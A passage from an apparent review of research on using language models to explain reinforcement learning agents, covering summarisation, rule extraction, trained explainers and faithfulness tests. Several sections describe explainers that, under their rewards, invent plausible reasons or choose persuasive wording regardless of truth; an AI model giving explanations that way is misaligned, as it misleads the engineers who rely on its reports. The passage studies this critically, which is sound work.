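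GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the summaries from a prompt that combined general instructions, a task description, the buffer and an output specification. According to the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues asked the model for recurring patterns, differences between episodes, and figures such as success rates. They also asked it to work out how far the agent could see and to avoid "general or trivial statements". The model had to estimate the success rate and the number of steps from thousands of words of captions, although a few lines of code could have computed both exactly and put them in the prompt.

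### Summaries of summaries

Fifty runs of Unlock fit into one prompt, but Crafter's episodes are much longer, and each step also includes the player's inventory and health. When a buffer exceeds the language model's limit, SySLLM divides it into parts that fit, summarises each part, and then summarises the summaries:

T = S(S(part 1), S(part 2), …, S(part M))

If the combined summaries are still too long, the process repeats. For example, with a limit of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), a buffer of 450,000 tokens would have to be split into at least five parts. Five summaries of 1,000 tokens each would then fit in one final prompt.

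Summarizing a record in parts and then combining the summaries works for a record of any length, but each round loses information. Suppose an agent gets stuck about once in every ten runs, and a record of fifty runs is split into five equal parts. Each partial summary might leave out its one failure as an exception, and then the final summary can't report that the agent got stuck five times. Words such as "often" also lose their meaning, because the last prompt contains no events to count. A program could guard against this by passing exact counts along with the text.

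The same procedure could summarise the runs of agents that are language models. Their transcripts are already text, so they need no captioner. But a transcript also includes the agent's stated reasons, and a summariser could easily repeat these as findings about the agent's behaviour.

### Picking one summary

GPT-4 Turbo writes a somewhat different summary each time, so SySLLM asks for several and chooses one. Like ELLM, it compares texts by converting each one into a list of numbers, here φ(Tᵢ) for summary Tᵢ. SySLLM averages the K lists to find their centre c and measures each summary's distance from it:

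c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T_K)) / K

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

It then ranks the distances and picks the summary whose rank is closest to K/2. With four summaries at distances of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.41, it picks the one at 0.15. Admoni and colleagues expect summaries near the centre to be general and those further out to contain more detail, so they choose a middling distance to get some of both.

The method chooses a summary by comparing the four with one another, and no step compares them with the buffer. If one summary includes an invented strategy that the others don't mention, it will probably be far from the centre and won't be chosen. But any mistake that all four share will also be in the chosen summary.

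### What the summaries claimed

The summaries of the three Unlock agents included these claims:

| Agent | Claims |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed | It turns towards the nearest key or door. Once it has the key, it looks for the door. It usually needs 15–25 steps and earns close to the maximum reward. |
| Short-sighted | It follows a "right-wall method", moving forward until something blocks it. It reacts only to nearby objects. |
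| Random | Its behaviour has no structure. It toggles doors repeatedly, and picks up keys and drops them without using them. |

The three descriptions differ enough that a reader could use them to tell the agents apart. The claim about the wall is the most interesting because it may explain how the short-sighted agent finds a door it usually can't see. That claim is also worth testing because it is specific enough to be proven wrong.

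The full summary of the goal-directed agent, which Admoni and colleagues print in the appendix, is less convincing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it had analysed 70 episodes, but the buffer held only 50; 70 is the maximum number of steps in the prompt. It also described rewards as often close to the maximum, but under the task's formula a run of 15 to 25 steps earns between 0.68 and 0.81.

GPT-4 Turbo also found "no evidence of the agent being stuck". The best agent fails in 7% of its runs, so it should fail three or four times in fifty, and the chance of no failures is under 3%. The summary doesn't explain why the agent fails, and a reader might conclude that it never does.

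The summary also described the goal-directed agent's decisions as heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision, which is almost exactly what GPT-4 Turbo wrote about the short-sighted agent. But the goal-directed agent had a much wider view, given as 7 × 7 tiles in the main text and 11 × 11 in the appendix. The prompt asked about the field of vision and mentioned that it might be limited, so the description may have come from the prompt rather than from the runs.

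Admoni and colleagues support the claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door by citing its 93% success rate and short episodes. Those figures show that the agent is efficient, but an agent that swept each room in a fixed pattern might do equally well. A better test would be to find every step in the buffer at which a key was visible to one side and count how often the agent turned towards it.

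### How closely the summaries matched experts' accounts

Admoni and colleagues also recruited graduate students who had experience training agents. Three of them assessed each of eight agents by watching a 120-second video of it and writing a summary, following nearly the same instructions as GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers then split the summaries into points and compared the points, scoring a full match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0.

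Recall measures how much of the experts' accounts the language model covered. For m experts, where expert j made nⱼ points,

recall = (1/m) Σⱼ (total match score of expert j's points / nⱼ)

Suppose one expert made four points, and the language model's summary covers two fully, one partly and one not at all. Counting the partly covered point as half, the summary scores 2.5/4 = 0.625. If it covers four of another expert's five points fully and one partly, it scores 4.5/5 = 0.9. Recall is the average of the two scores, about 0.76.

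Precision measures the share of the language model's points that the experts supported. Each expert saw the points they had not made themselves and marked them as matched (1), partly matched (0.5) or not matched (0). Suppose a summary has four points, which one expert scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and another scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The precision scores are 2.5/4 = 0.625 and 3.5/4 = 0.875, which average 0.75. The paper's formula instead takes the highest score any expert gave each point, which would give 0.875. But the paper mostly reports plain averages of the experts' scores, which is stricter.

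| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Both measures average above 0.8, but four of the eight agents fall below 0.8 on at least one measure, and Dynamic Obstacles falls below it on both, although Admoni and colleagues describe both measures as consistently above 0.8. Three of the figures don't match the experts' individual scores. For example, recall for Crossing should be 0.889. Correcting all three hardly changes the overall means.

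The experts differed a lot. The summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's. With only three experts per agent, a different group could easily have produced a recall of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.687.

A larger problem is that the scores compare the summaries with other people's impressions of a two-minute video. A video that short may contain no failures, in which case the expert will not fault a summary for omitting them and its score will not drop. Experts also judged many of the language model's points only after reading them, and it is easy to agree that an agent "consistently avoids lava" if the video shows no accident. They did reject some points, and all three dismissed the claim that the Crossing agent frequently checks for walls in its path.

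The summary of Crafter's random agent had the highest precision. In it, GPT-4 Turbo reported that the agent often chose to do nothing. This agent picks uniformly among 17 actions, so it should choose to do nothing about 6% of the time, as often as it chooses any other action. Perhaps the log also included idle steps while the player was asleep. If not, the claim is false, and counting the actions in the buffer would have shown this more reliably than watching a video.

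The evaluation is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could turn a long record into an account that people who know the field would mostly accept. Participants in a separate user study also preferred the summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The evaluation is much weaker evidence that the accounts describe the policies accurately, because nobody tested the claims on the agents.

### Finding the patterns without a language model

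Terra and colleagues, most of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, wanted explanations that a program could check. One of their agents adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas in a simulated network. Their system answers a question as follows:

1. The trained agent runs for at least 10,000 steps, and a database stores its states, actions and rewards.
2. The user asks, for example, "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns this into a database query, such as `SELECT * FROM replay WHERE action = 'uptilt'`.
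3. A program replaces each number in the selected states with a level, such as low, medium or high.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, puts similar states into groups.
5. Within each group, the program keeps the most frequent combinations of levels until they cover a set share of the group, usually 70%.
6. The program keeps every feature that has the same level in all the remaining combinations. Together these features form a condition.
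7. A template joins the conditions with "OR" and writes the answer.

Suppose a group in Unlock contains ten moments when the agent toggled the door:

| Holding the key | Door ahead | Wall on the left | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The top two rows cover 80% of the group, so the program drops the third. The wall differs between the remaining rows, so the program leaves it out, which gives "I toggle when I am holding the key and the door is ahead." Dropping the third row prevents a single odd move from ruining the explanation, as it can in Hayes and Shah's method. But it also hides that the agent sometimes tries the door without a key, which an engineer looking for faults would want to know.

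The language model is never given the data. Terra and colleagues tried having DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B write the final text, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. These models are small by current standards, and a larger one might do better, but a template takes almost no compute and can't omit a condition.

The program can set the boundary between low and high levels wherever it best separates the agent's actions, so its labels may not match the ones engineers use. If engineers call a signal high above 13 decibels and the program moves the boundary to 10, the sentence "I do this when the signal is high" will mislead them, even though it is accurate by the program's definition.

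### Running the explanation as a policy

Because the text has a fixed form, Terra and colleagues can convert it into rules that choose actions. They tried several ways to weight each pair of a condition and an action, and the best was

weight = times the agent took the action under the condition / times the condition occurred

In a new state, the program adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If a condition occurred 100 times, and the agent toggled the door 80 times and turned left 15 times, the program toggles the door. When no condition matches, the program uses the nearest condition.

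This allows two tests. The fidelity test checks how often the rules produce the agent's recorded action. The performance test uses the rules to select actions and measures the resulting reward.

Across the four environments, the rules matched the agent's action 74.7% of the time with two levels per feature and 80.2% with five. The extra levels lengthened the average explanation from 15 conditions to about 20. Terra and colleagues calculated these percentages on the same recorded data they used to produce the explanations, so they show how well the text summarizes that data, but not how well it predicts new runs.

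Rules can also have a high overall match with the agent while almost never choosing one of its actions. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, two-level rules matched the agent 87.9% of the time. But when Terra and colleagues measured the share of the agent's choices that the rules recovered for each action, the average was only 62.7%. The agent has three possible actions, so this is about what we would expect if the rules reproduced two of them well and almost never chose the third. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%.

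Those five-level rules got the car up the hill in some episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the two-level rules matched the agent's moves about 73% of the time but kept the pole up for only 17% of the longest time recorded. A few wrong moves at critical moments are enough to drop the pole, so a reader who relied on these rules would still be badly wrong about how a run ends.

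In the antenna task, the rules that matched the agent best did not perform best:

| Controller | Match with the agent's actions | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Terra and colleagues' rules, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Terra and colleagues' rules, six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| The same, with thresholds tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

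The two-level rules suit an operator who wants to replace the neural network with something readable, because they earn nearly as much reward as the agent. But they act differently from the agent almost 30% of the time, so the tuned six-level rules are better for understanding it. High reward doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a different strategy may work just as well.

SySLLM's free text can express patterns that a list of levels can't, such as following a wall, but it is harder to convert into rules. For example, a participant in the user study took the "right-wall method" to mean that the agent always turns right when it hits a wall. But someone who walks through a maze with their right hand on the wall turns left when the way ahead is blocked. To test the claim, a programmer would have to write both versions and count how often each one chose the short-sighted agent's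 next move.

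## Can a language model be trained to explain agents better?

Most explainers use a language model as its developer released it, and researchers improve the explanations by changing the evidence in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with decision paths. They can also train the explainer or have it search through many drafts. The Frogger translator from 2018 was an early trained explainer, but it learned to reproduce the reasons people gave for their own moves. In 2025, two groups tried newer methods on language models that explain reinforcement learning agents. The models' scores rose a lot, but a higher score didn't always mean a more accurate explanation.

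### Prompting, searching and fine-tuning

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on two agents trained with PPO. One agent balances the pole in CartPole. The other plays Lunar Lander, where it tries to land a spacecraft on a pad by firing the left, right or main engine, or doing nothing. Each explanation covers one action, and the language model bases it on the state, the action and a list of attributions. These are calculated from the policy network with Integrated Gradients, a method comparable to Shapley values.

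The baseline is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to reason step by step. The prompt also includes a description of the physics and warnings about common mistakes, such as thinking that the left engine corrects a tilt to the right.

The second method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs. It starts with a chain-of-thought explanation and then repeats these steps four times:

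1. Choose a promising explanation from those written so far.
2. Have a critic, also a language model, list its errors.
3. Have the explainer rewrite it.
4. Have an evaluator, another language model, score the new version.

The evaluator gives up to two points each for soundness, fidelity and fluency. An explanation can collect several scores r, and its quality is

Q = (mean(r) + min(r)) / 2

so scores of 6 and 2 give a Q of 3, below their mean of 4. The search picks the explanation with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where n counts the visits to that explanation, N counts the visits to the one it came from, and c is a constant. The second term favours explanations that the search has rarely tried. The search needs about 16 calls to a language model per explanation and leaves the model itself unchanged.

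Supervised fine-tuning changes the model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote 500 explanations for each environment, and the researchers checked them by hand. Three other models then learned to reproduce these explanations from the state, action and attributions alone.

Experts scored the results on 15 states per environment, over three runs. Soundness, from 0 to 2, measures whether the explanation gets the physics right and shows how the action serves the agent's goal. Fidelity, also from 0 to 2, measures whether it names the inputs with the largest attributions. These are the soundness scores for Lunar Lander:

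| Language model | Chain of thought | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

The fidelity scores were all within 0.15 of these. In CartPole, which has simpler physics, all three fine-tuned models scored a perfect 2.00.

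Fine-tuning brought the smallest model close to its teacher's performance, and the fine-tuned model needs only one call per explanation. However, o1-preview got a perfect score with the plain prompt, and current reasoning models would probably do as well. Fine-tuning on this task is therefore mainly useful to someone who needs a small, cheap explainer.

Searching after fine-tuning made the results worse. The smallest model's score fell from 1.90 to 1.48, perhaps because its training hadn't included the critic's prompts. The search also depended heavily on its evaluator, since good criticism helps little if the search then keeps the wrong draft. Replacing Llama 70B with DeepSeek R1 as the evaluator raised soundness from 1.22 to 1.90, while replacing only the critic raised it to just 1.27.

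### A score that excuses the agent

An explainer can get a high fidelity score by repeating the top attributions in sensible sentences, since the attributions are already in the prompt. Nobody changed the top-ranked inputs to see whether the agent would act differently.

A worse problem is that the soundness score assumes the agent's action makes sense. Belouadah and colleagues give an example of a claim that scores 0, that the agent "pushes left to move away from the pad", because it contradicts the agent's goal. But a badly trained lander might steer away from the pad, which would make the claim true. An explainer trained on this score will learn to give a good reason for every action, including the faulty ones that an engineer most needs to know about.

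Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the expert scorers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 voted on 198 Lunar Lander explanations. Their agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement (the paper's abstract gives 0.77). The models correctly labelled 125 of the 148 fully sound explanations, about two thirds of the unsound ones, and only one of the 12 that were partly sound. They often gave full marks to fluent text that got a few things right and was vague about the rest, so using their scores as a training reward would encourage such text.

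### Rewarding a correct guess

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, use a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. They tested it on agents that control units in small StarCraft II battles. The explainer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, gets a unit's last three states and actions and its current state, but not the action it has to explain, and writes a paragraph about what the unit is doing. A second language model, the reader, gets the same record plus the paragraph and completes the sentence "Therefore, the missing action is". The reward is higher the more strongly the reader favours the action the agent took.

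If the explainer could see the action, it could earn the reward by simply stating it. Without the action, it has to learn how this agent tends to behave. Each sentence k also earns its own reward:

rₖ = p(true action | first k sentences) − p(true action | first k − 1 sentences)

In an example with invented numbers, the reader gives the true action a probability of 0.20 before reading the paragraph, 0.50 after the first sentence and 0.45 after the second. The first sentence scores 0.30 and the second scores -0.05.

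The readers are three small language models, and they sometimes misinterpret a good explanation. In one example, the explanation pointed to an attack on enemy 0, but the reader gave that action a probability of 11% and an attack on enemy 2 a probability of 28%. Yang and colleagues therefore train a generative model, called a rectified flow, to produce scores like the readers', and they take the reward from its scores instead of directly from the readers'.

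The flow starts with random noise z₀, one number for each possible action, and gradually moves these numbers towards a plausible set of reader scores z₁. In training, it sees points on the straight line between the two, zₜ = tz₁ + (1 − t)z₀, and a network φ learns which way to move by minimising

‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, zₜ)‖²

The network also takes in the record and the explanation. Its scores vary with the starting noise, much as different people would disagree about the same paragraph. The reward is the average score of the true action. The network trains only on cases where a reader guessed correctly. In the example above, it ranked enemy 0 first, at 33%. When readers had misunderstood explanations that another language model, o1-mini, judged to be good, the network chose the true action about 80% of the time, compared with about 5% for explanations o1-mini judged to be bad.

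Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to use a flow. They assume that a reader's score is a human's score plus random noise of size σᵣ. With |A| possible actions, they bound the distance between the reward and human judgment as follows:

with the flow: ε + L√|A| · |σ − σᵣ|
without the flow: ε′ + √|A| · σᵣ

Here ε and ε′ are training errors, σ is the size of the flow's starting noise, and L is usually close to 1. If σ is close to σᵣ, the second term in the flow's bound is almost zero. But the proof mistakenly sets the distance between the noisy scores and the human ones to zero, while the paper's next result gives it as √|A| · σᵣ. When this distance is included, the flow's guarantee is no better than the other one, so the case for the flow depends on the experiments.

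| Explainer | Agent's action correctly inferred |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, without training | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned on example explanations | 58.2% |
| Rewarded with the readers' own scores | 64.0% |
| Best competing method | 72.2% |
| Rewarded with the flow's scores | 76.4% |

GPT-4o made these guesses, so the gains carried over to a model that was not used in training. Every trained explainer was first fine-tuned on explanations written by o1-mini. This step was essential, as the full method reached only 45.7% without it.

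The other experiments provide little evidence about explaining a trained agent. In two of them, the "decision" is the correct answer to an exam or maths question, so the explainer is rewarded for leading the reader to the right answer. The only test with human readers, which had 45 participants, used the maths questions. Another experiment uses the text to guide household robots and measures whether they finish their tasks.

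### The right action for an invented reason

The StarCraft result is still an advance over prompting, because the explainer has learned from this agent's behaviour and its text carries information about what the agent will do next. But the explainer is rewarded only for getting the action right, so it can invent the reason.

Before training, the explainer in one of the paper's success stories wrongly expected a unit to move east. After training, it correctly predicted that the unit would move north, and suggested "better cover or better line-of-sight" as the reason. The explainer had no evidence of cover, because the record lists the positions, health and weapon readiness of the visible units but not the terrain. The explanation was rewarded because it predicted the correct direction.

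When Yang and colleagues hid the names of actions in the explanations, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 74.3%, so the rest of the text usually gave enough hints to identify the action. But text can hint at an action, or name it, without explaining why the agent chose it.

Yang and colleagues also don't report how GPT-4o scores without an explanation, so we don't know how much of the 76.4% it could have achieved anyway. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. The researchers asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. On several datasets, models that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, and explanations changed their predictions little. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was a dummy that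 only revealed which class each label stood for.

### Choosing what to reward

An explainer learns whatever its reward measures, and rewards that sound similar can favour different explanations. Suppose a version of Unlock contains several keys, and the agent always takes the nearest one, whatever its colour. In one room, the door is yellow and the nearest key happens to be yellow too.

| What earns the reward | "It took the yellow key because the door is yellow." | "It took the nearest key." |
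|---|---|---|
| A reader finds the explanation convincing | High | Lower |
| A reader predicts the agent in rooms where the nearest key fits | High | High |
| A reader predicts the agent in rooms where it doesn't fit | Low | High |
| The explanation names only inputs that change the action | Low | High |

Persuading a reader is the worst of these goals, because the false explanation is more persuasive. Prediction is a better goal but, as in any simulation test, the two explanations have to predict different actions in the rooms used. Two papers from 2026 show how much the choice of goal matters, although neither explains a separate reinforcement learning agent. One trains a language model to help people recognise AI-written text, and the other trains language models to explain their own answers.

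Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, reward an explanation for its effect on people. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read a text with a few hints and judged whether a person or an AI had written it. A small neural network learned to predict these decisions. It then served as a simulated reader while the explainer trained. If q is the predicted chance that a person decides correctly, then

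reward = max(1 + log q, −5)

A hint that gives people a 90% chance of being right earns 0.89, and one that leaves them with a 10% chance earns −1.30.

In a new experiment with 693 people, the trained explainer's readers were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. For explainers trained on three other rewards, the figure was 51% to 55%. One of these three was trained by the same method, but with a language model in place of the volunteers. The model was a poor substitute, since it was right 76.4% of the time and the real volunteers had been right only 51.3% of the time. The same problem could affect Yang and colleagues' method, which relies on language models as readers. Results also depend on which language model is the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training a model to explain its behaviour helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained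 specific predictions that were often wrong.

However, an explanation can improve people's decisions without giving honest reasons. Shu and colleagues describe two hints about the same AI-written post, which contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". One hint calls the phrase a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, and the other calls it informal and emotive, which suggests a person. An explainer that can tell who wrote a text could learn to persuade readers of the right answer by choosing whichever description points to it.

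Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for naming what changed its answer. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, it earns a reward of 1 for mentioning "secretly" in its explanation and 0 for omitting it. If its answer stays the same, it earns 1 for omitting the word. The training cases are split evenly between changed and unchanged answers, so a model that always mentions the added word averages only 0.5.

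Before training, whether an added word mattered was almost uncorrelated with whether the model mentioned it. Training raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. For added hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.66 and 0.61. (The paper gives the same pair of figures for a simpler yes-or-no test, so one pair may be a copying error.) Training on one kind of addition hardly helped with the other. The explanations also became shorter. The program that detects mentions only looks for forms of the added word, so it would presumably count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a mention.

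This reward comes closest to testing whether an explanation is faithful, and it would work well when the agent is separate from the explainer. An experimenter could run the key-recolouring test in Unlock and reward the explainer for mentioning colour only if the agent's action changed. Cheah and colleagues had to label which additions mattered before training began, and those labels can become outdated as training changes the model's answers. An Unlock policy stays the same while its explainer trains, so the labels would remain correct.

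Keeping the agent fixed also prevents it from changing to suit the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a language model when its stated rules agree with its behaviour, and training can change either one to produce the agreement. Training the explanations raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead reduced the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training the behaviour is useful for safety, but doing the same to the Unlock agent would teach it to match colours because the explainer had said that it did.

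## Does the explanation describe this agent or what the language model expects?

An explainer may ignore the evidence it receives, even with a better prompt or extra training. Without reading any recordings from Unlock, a language model can write that an agent fetches the key and takes it to the door. A competent agent usually does this, so a reader who checks the recordings will find nothing wrong. But the same account is wrong for the agents that most need explaining, such as those that have learned an odd habit. Human checkers may also miss the error, because experts like those who assessed SySLLM's summaries know the same games and probably expect the same behavior.

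Prior knowledge is also useful, because an explainer has to know what the numbers in a record mean. The aim is for the evidence to overrule expectations when the two conflict. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far it should do so:

P(strategy | record) ∝ P(strategy) × P(record | strategy)

The first factor on the right is how likely the strategy seemed beforehand, and the second is how well it predicts the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explainer starts out giving a 90% chance that the engineer in Zhang and colleagues' rescue mission follows Rescue and a 10% chance that it follows Search. If both strategies predict the record equally well, the explainer should stay at 90% for Rescue. If the record is 20 times as likely under Search as under Rescue, the weights become 0.9 × 1 for Rescue and 0.1 × 20 for Search, and the chance of Search rises to 2/2.9, or 69%.

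An explainer that ignores the record stays at 90% for Rescue whatever the engineer does. Without a decision path, GPT-4 behaved much like this and failed to recognise Search in any ambiguous decision. But if the engineer does follow Rescue, an explainer that ignores the record will write the same sentence as one that reads it carefully. A test can tell them apart only if it includes agents or situations for which the obvious guess is wrong.

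### Predicting the agent's next move

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict an agent from its recent behaviour. They recorded about 2,000 steps by trained agents in standard control tasks, which ranged from MountainCar to a robot arm that moves blocks. (The paper's text counts seven tasks and its appendix lists eight.) GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 received a description of the task and the agent's latest states, actions and rewards. They then answered four kinds of question:

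- Given the next state, what will the agent do?
- Given two successive states, which action came between them?
- Given a state and an action, will each number in the state rise, fall or stay the same?
- Given an action and the state that followed it, what was the state before?

These are the average accuracies for the first and third questions, with the steps in the history numbered:

| Language model | MountainCar, action | Acrobot, action | Pendulum, action | MountainCar, state | Acrobot, state |
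|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 46.4% | 17.5% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.6% | 45.0% | 3.5% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.1% | 64.7% | 12.4% | 40.7% | 0.4% |

In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm by turning the joint in the middle. Acrobot and MountainCar each have three actions, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. In Pendulum, the action is a continuous force, which the researchers divided into ten ranges, so a random guess would be right a tenth of the time.

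Accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks. The state predictions look worst, partly because a prediction apparently had to be right about every number in the state. MountainCar's state has two numbers and Acrobot's has six. The language models did no better than choosing "rise" or "fall" at random, which would get all six right about 1.6% of the time.

Some of the low scores came from the form of the question. When Lu and colleagues asked for the force in Pendulum as a number and sorted the answers into ranges themselves, Llama 3 8B's best score rose from 10.9% to 47.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 39.2% to 56.8%. The models could evidently estimate the force to some extent but had difficulty sorting it into ranges.

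A longer history usually helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. With Llama 3 70B, predictions of the agent's actions sometimes got worse as the history grew. The decline was clearer in MountainCar, where too much history hurt predictions of the next state. Removing the task description also hurt most predictions, although the numbers in the history stayed the same. The predictions therefore depended on information about the task as well as on the history.

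The good scores in MountainCar don't show how much the models learned from the agent's history. The prompt described the agent as "optimally trained", so a model that could work out the best move would often match the agent without reading the history. Lu and colleagues compared the scores with random guessing, but a rule such as "repeat the last action" would be harder to beat, because an agent that rocks a car up a hill often accelerates in the same direction for several steps. A better test would include an agent that had learned to drive badly, because working out the best move would often fail to predict its actions.

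Their manual review of 50 steps in MountainCar gives more direct evidence that the models sometimes describe what they expect instead of what the record shows. GPT-3.5 wrote that the agent had been accelerating to the right to gain momentum, when its last three actions had all been to the left. Someone might expect the agent to accelerate right because the flag is on that side. Llama 3 8B misread the history 18 times, GPT-3.5 three times and Llama 3 70B four times. All three models also warned that the car would overshoot the flag, although the episode ends successfully as soon as the car reaches or passes it.

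The human reviewer also expected the agent to act logically. The models had to judge whether a proposed next action was right, and GPT-3.5's judgments matched the agent's real choice 67% of the time. The reviewer marked only 60% correct, because the agent sometimes acted illogically and the reviewer counted those actions as wrong. The agent's real choice is the better standard for an explanation. A reviewer who marks down a correct prediction of an illogical action makes the same mistake as a language model that expects every agent to play well.

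The journal version, *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2025), lists "preexisting beliefs" about the best behaviour among the limits on the models' understanding. Newer models have since replaced all three models, and they would presumably make fewer simple errors, such as reading a position of −0.57 as 0.57. They may not rely less on expectations, though, because better knowledge of the task also brings stronger expectations about how an agent should behave.

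### Hiding the name of the game

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026), used newer models and looked only at failures, which a model can't explain by assuming the agent plays competently. They collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and may fall into a hole, and 44 in Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a longer one that included the game's documentation.

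The Frozen Lake prompt showed only the last two positions and the action between them. In the paper's example, the agent moves right and lands in a hole. The Lunar Lander prompt listed the last 50 steps. In one record, the lander's tilt grows from 0.51 to 2.06 radians (29 to 118 degrees), so it is tilted past horizontal when it hits the ground. Someone who knew only that it had crashed might blame a fast descent, but the record suggests that the tilt was the cause.

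To see how much the explanations depended on the models' familiarity with Lunar Lander, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues removed the game's name from the short prompt and reversed the order of the numbers describing the state. The three models then explained the same 44 failures again.

When the game was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on correctness but about the same or higher on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on every measure. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues infer that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had drawn on memorised knowledge of the game and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the record. They describe the differences as modest.

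The inference about GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 is reasonable, but the fall in correctness doesn't show that the models ignored the record. A list of unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret if you know it came from a lander, so the name may have helped the models read the evidence, which is a proper use of prior knowledge.

The disguise was also mild. If the prompt still contained phrases such as "fire main engine", a capable model could have recognised the game without its name. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues accept that their changes may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's improvement could therefore mean either that it needed no prior knowledge or that it still recognised the game.

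GPT-5 judged all the explanations, including its own. To assess correctness, it compared each one with an explanation written by a person. Language models sometimes favour text from their own family, so GPT-5's narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 is unreliable. But a constant preference would raise GPT-5's scores with and without the disguise, so it can't easily explain why they fell when the game was disguised. A more relevant risk is that the judge marked down correct explanations of the disguised game because they used different terms from the human version. One of the researchers read every explanation and found the judge mostly reliable.

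A stronger test would keep the game's name but change how the game works, so that knowledge of the original would cause errors instead of helping the explainer interpret the numbers. An experimenter could swap the effects of the left and right engines, train a new agent and collect its crashes. An explainer that relied on memory of the original game would attribute the crashes to the wrong engine, while one that used the record could detect that the lander was turning the other way.

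Even a correct account of a crash may explain little about the policy. "The lander tipped over" may be true, but it doesn't explain why the policy kept choosing actions that let the tilt grow. An engineer would have to test the policy to find that out.

### Checking a draft against the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model run such tests before giving its answer. (They are a different group from the one behind TalkToAgent.) Their method, FAX, explains the decisions of agents in Crafter. The language model is Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, and it has four tools:

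| Tool | What it provides | Used to draft | Used to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | An estimate of how much each input contributed to the action | Yes | No |
| HIGHLIGHTS | The five most important steps of the episode | Yes | No |
| MACE | A similar state in which the agent acts differently | Yes | Yes |
| State editing | The agent's action after a requested change to the state | Yes | Yes |

Kim and colleagues use a tool for checking only if running the policy directly settles whether the tool's output is true. They call such tools "inherently faithful". If s′ is an edited state, the claim "the agent would move left in s′" is true exactly when

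π(s′) = left.

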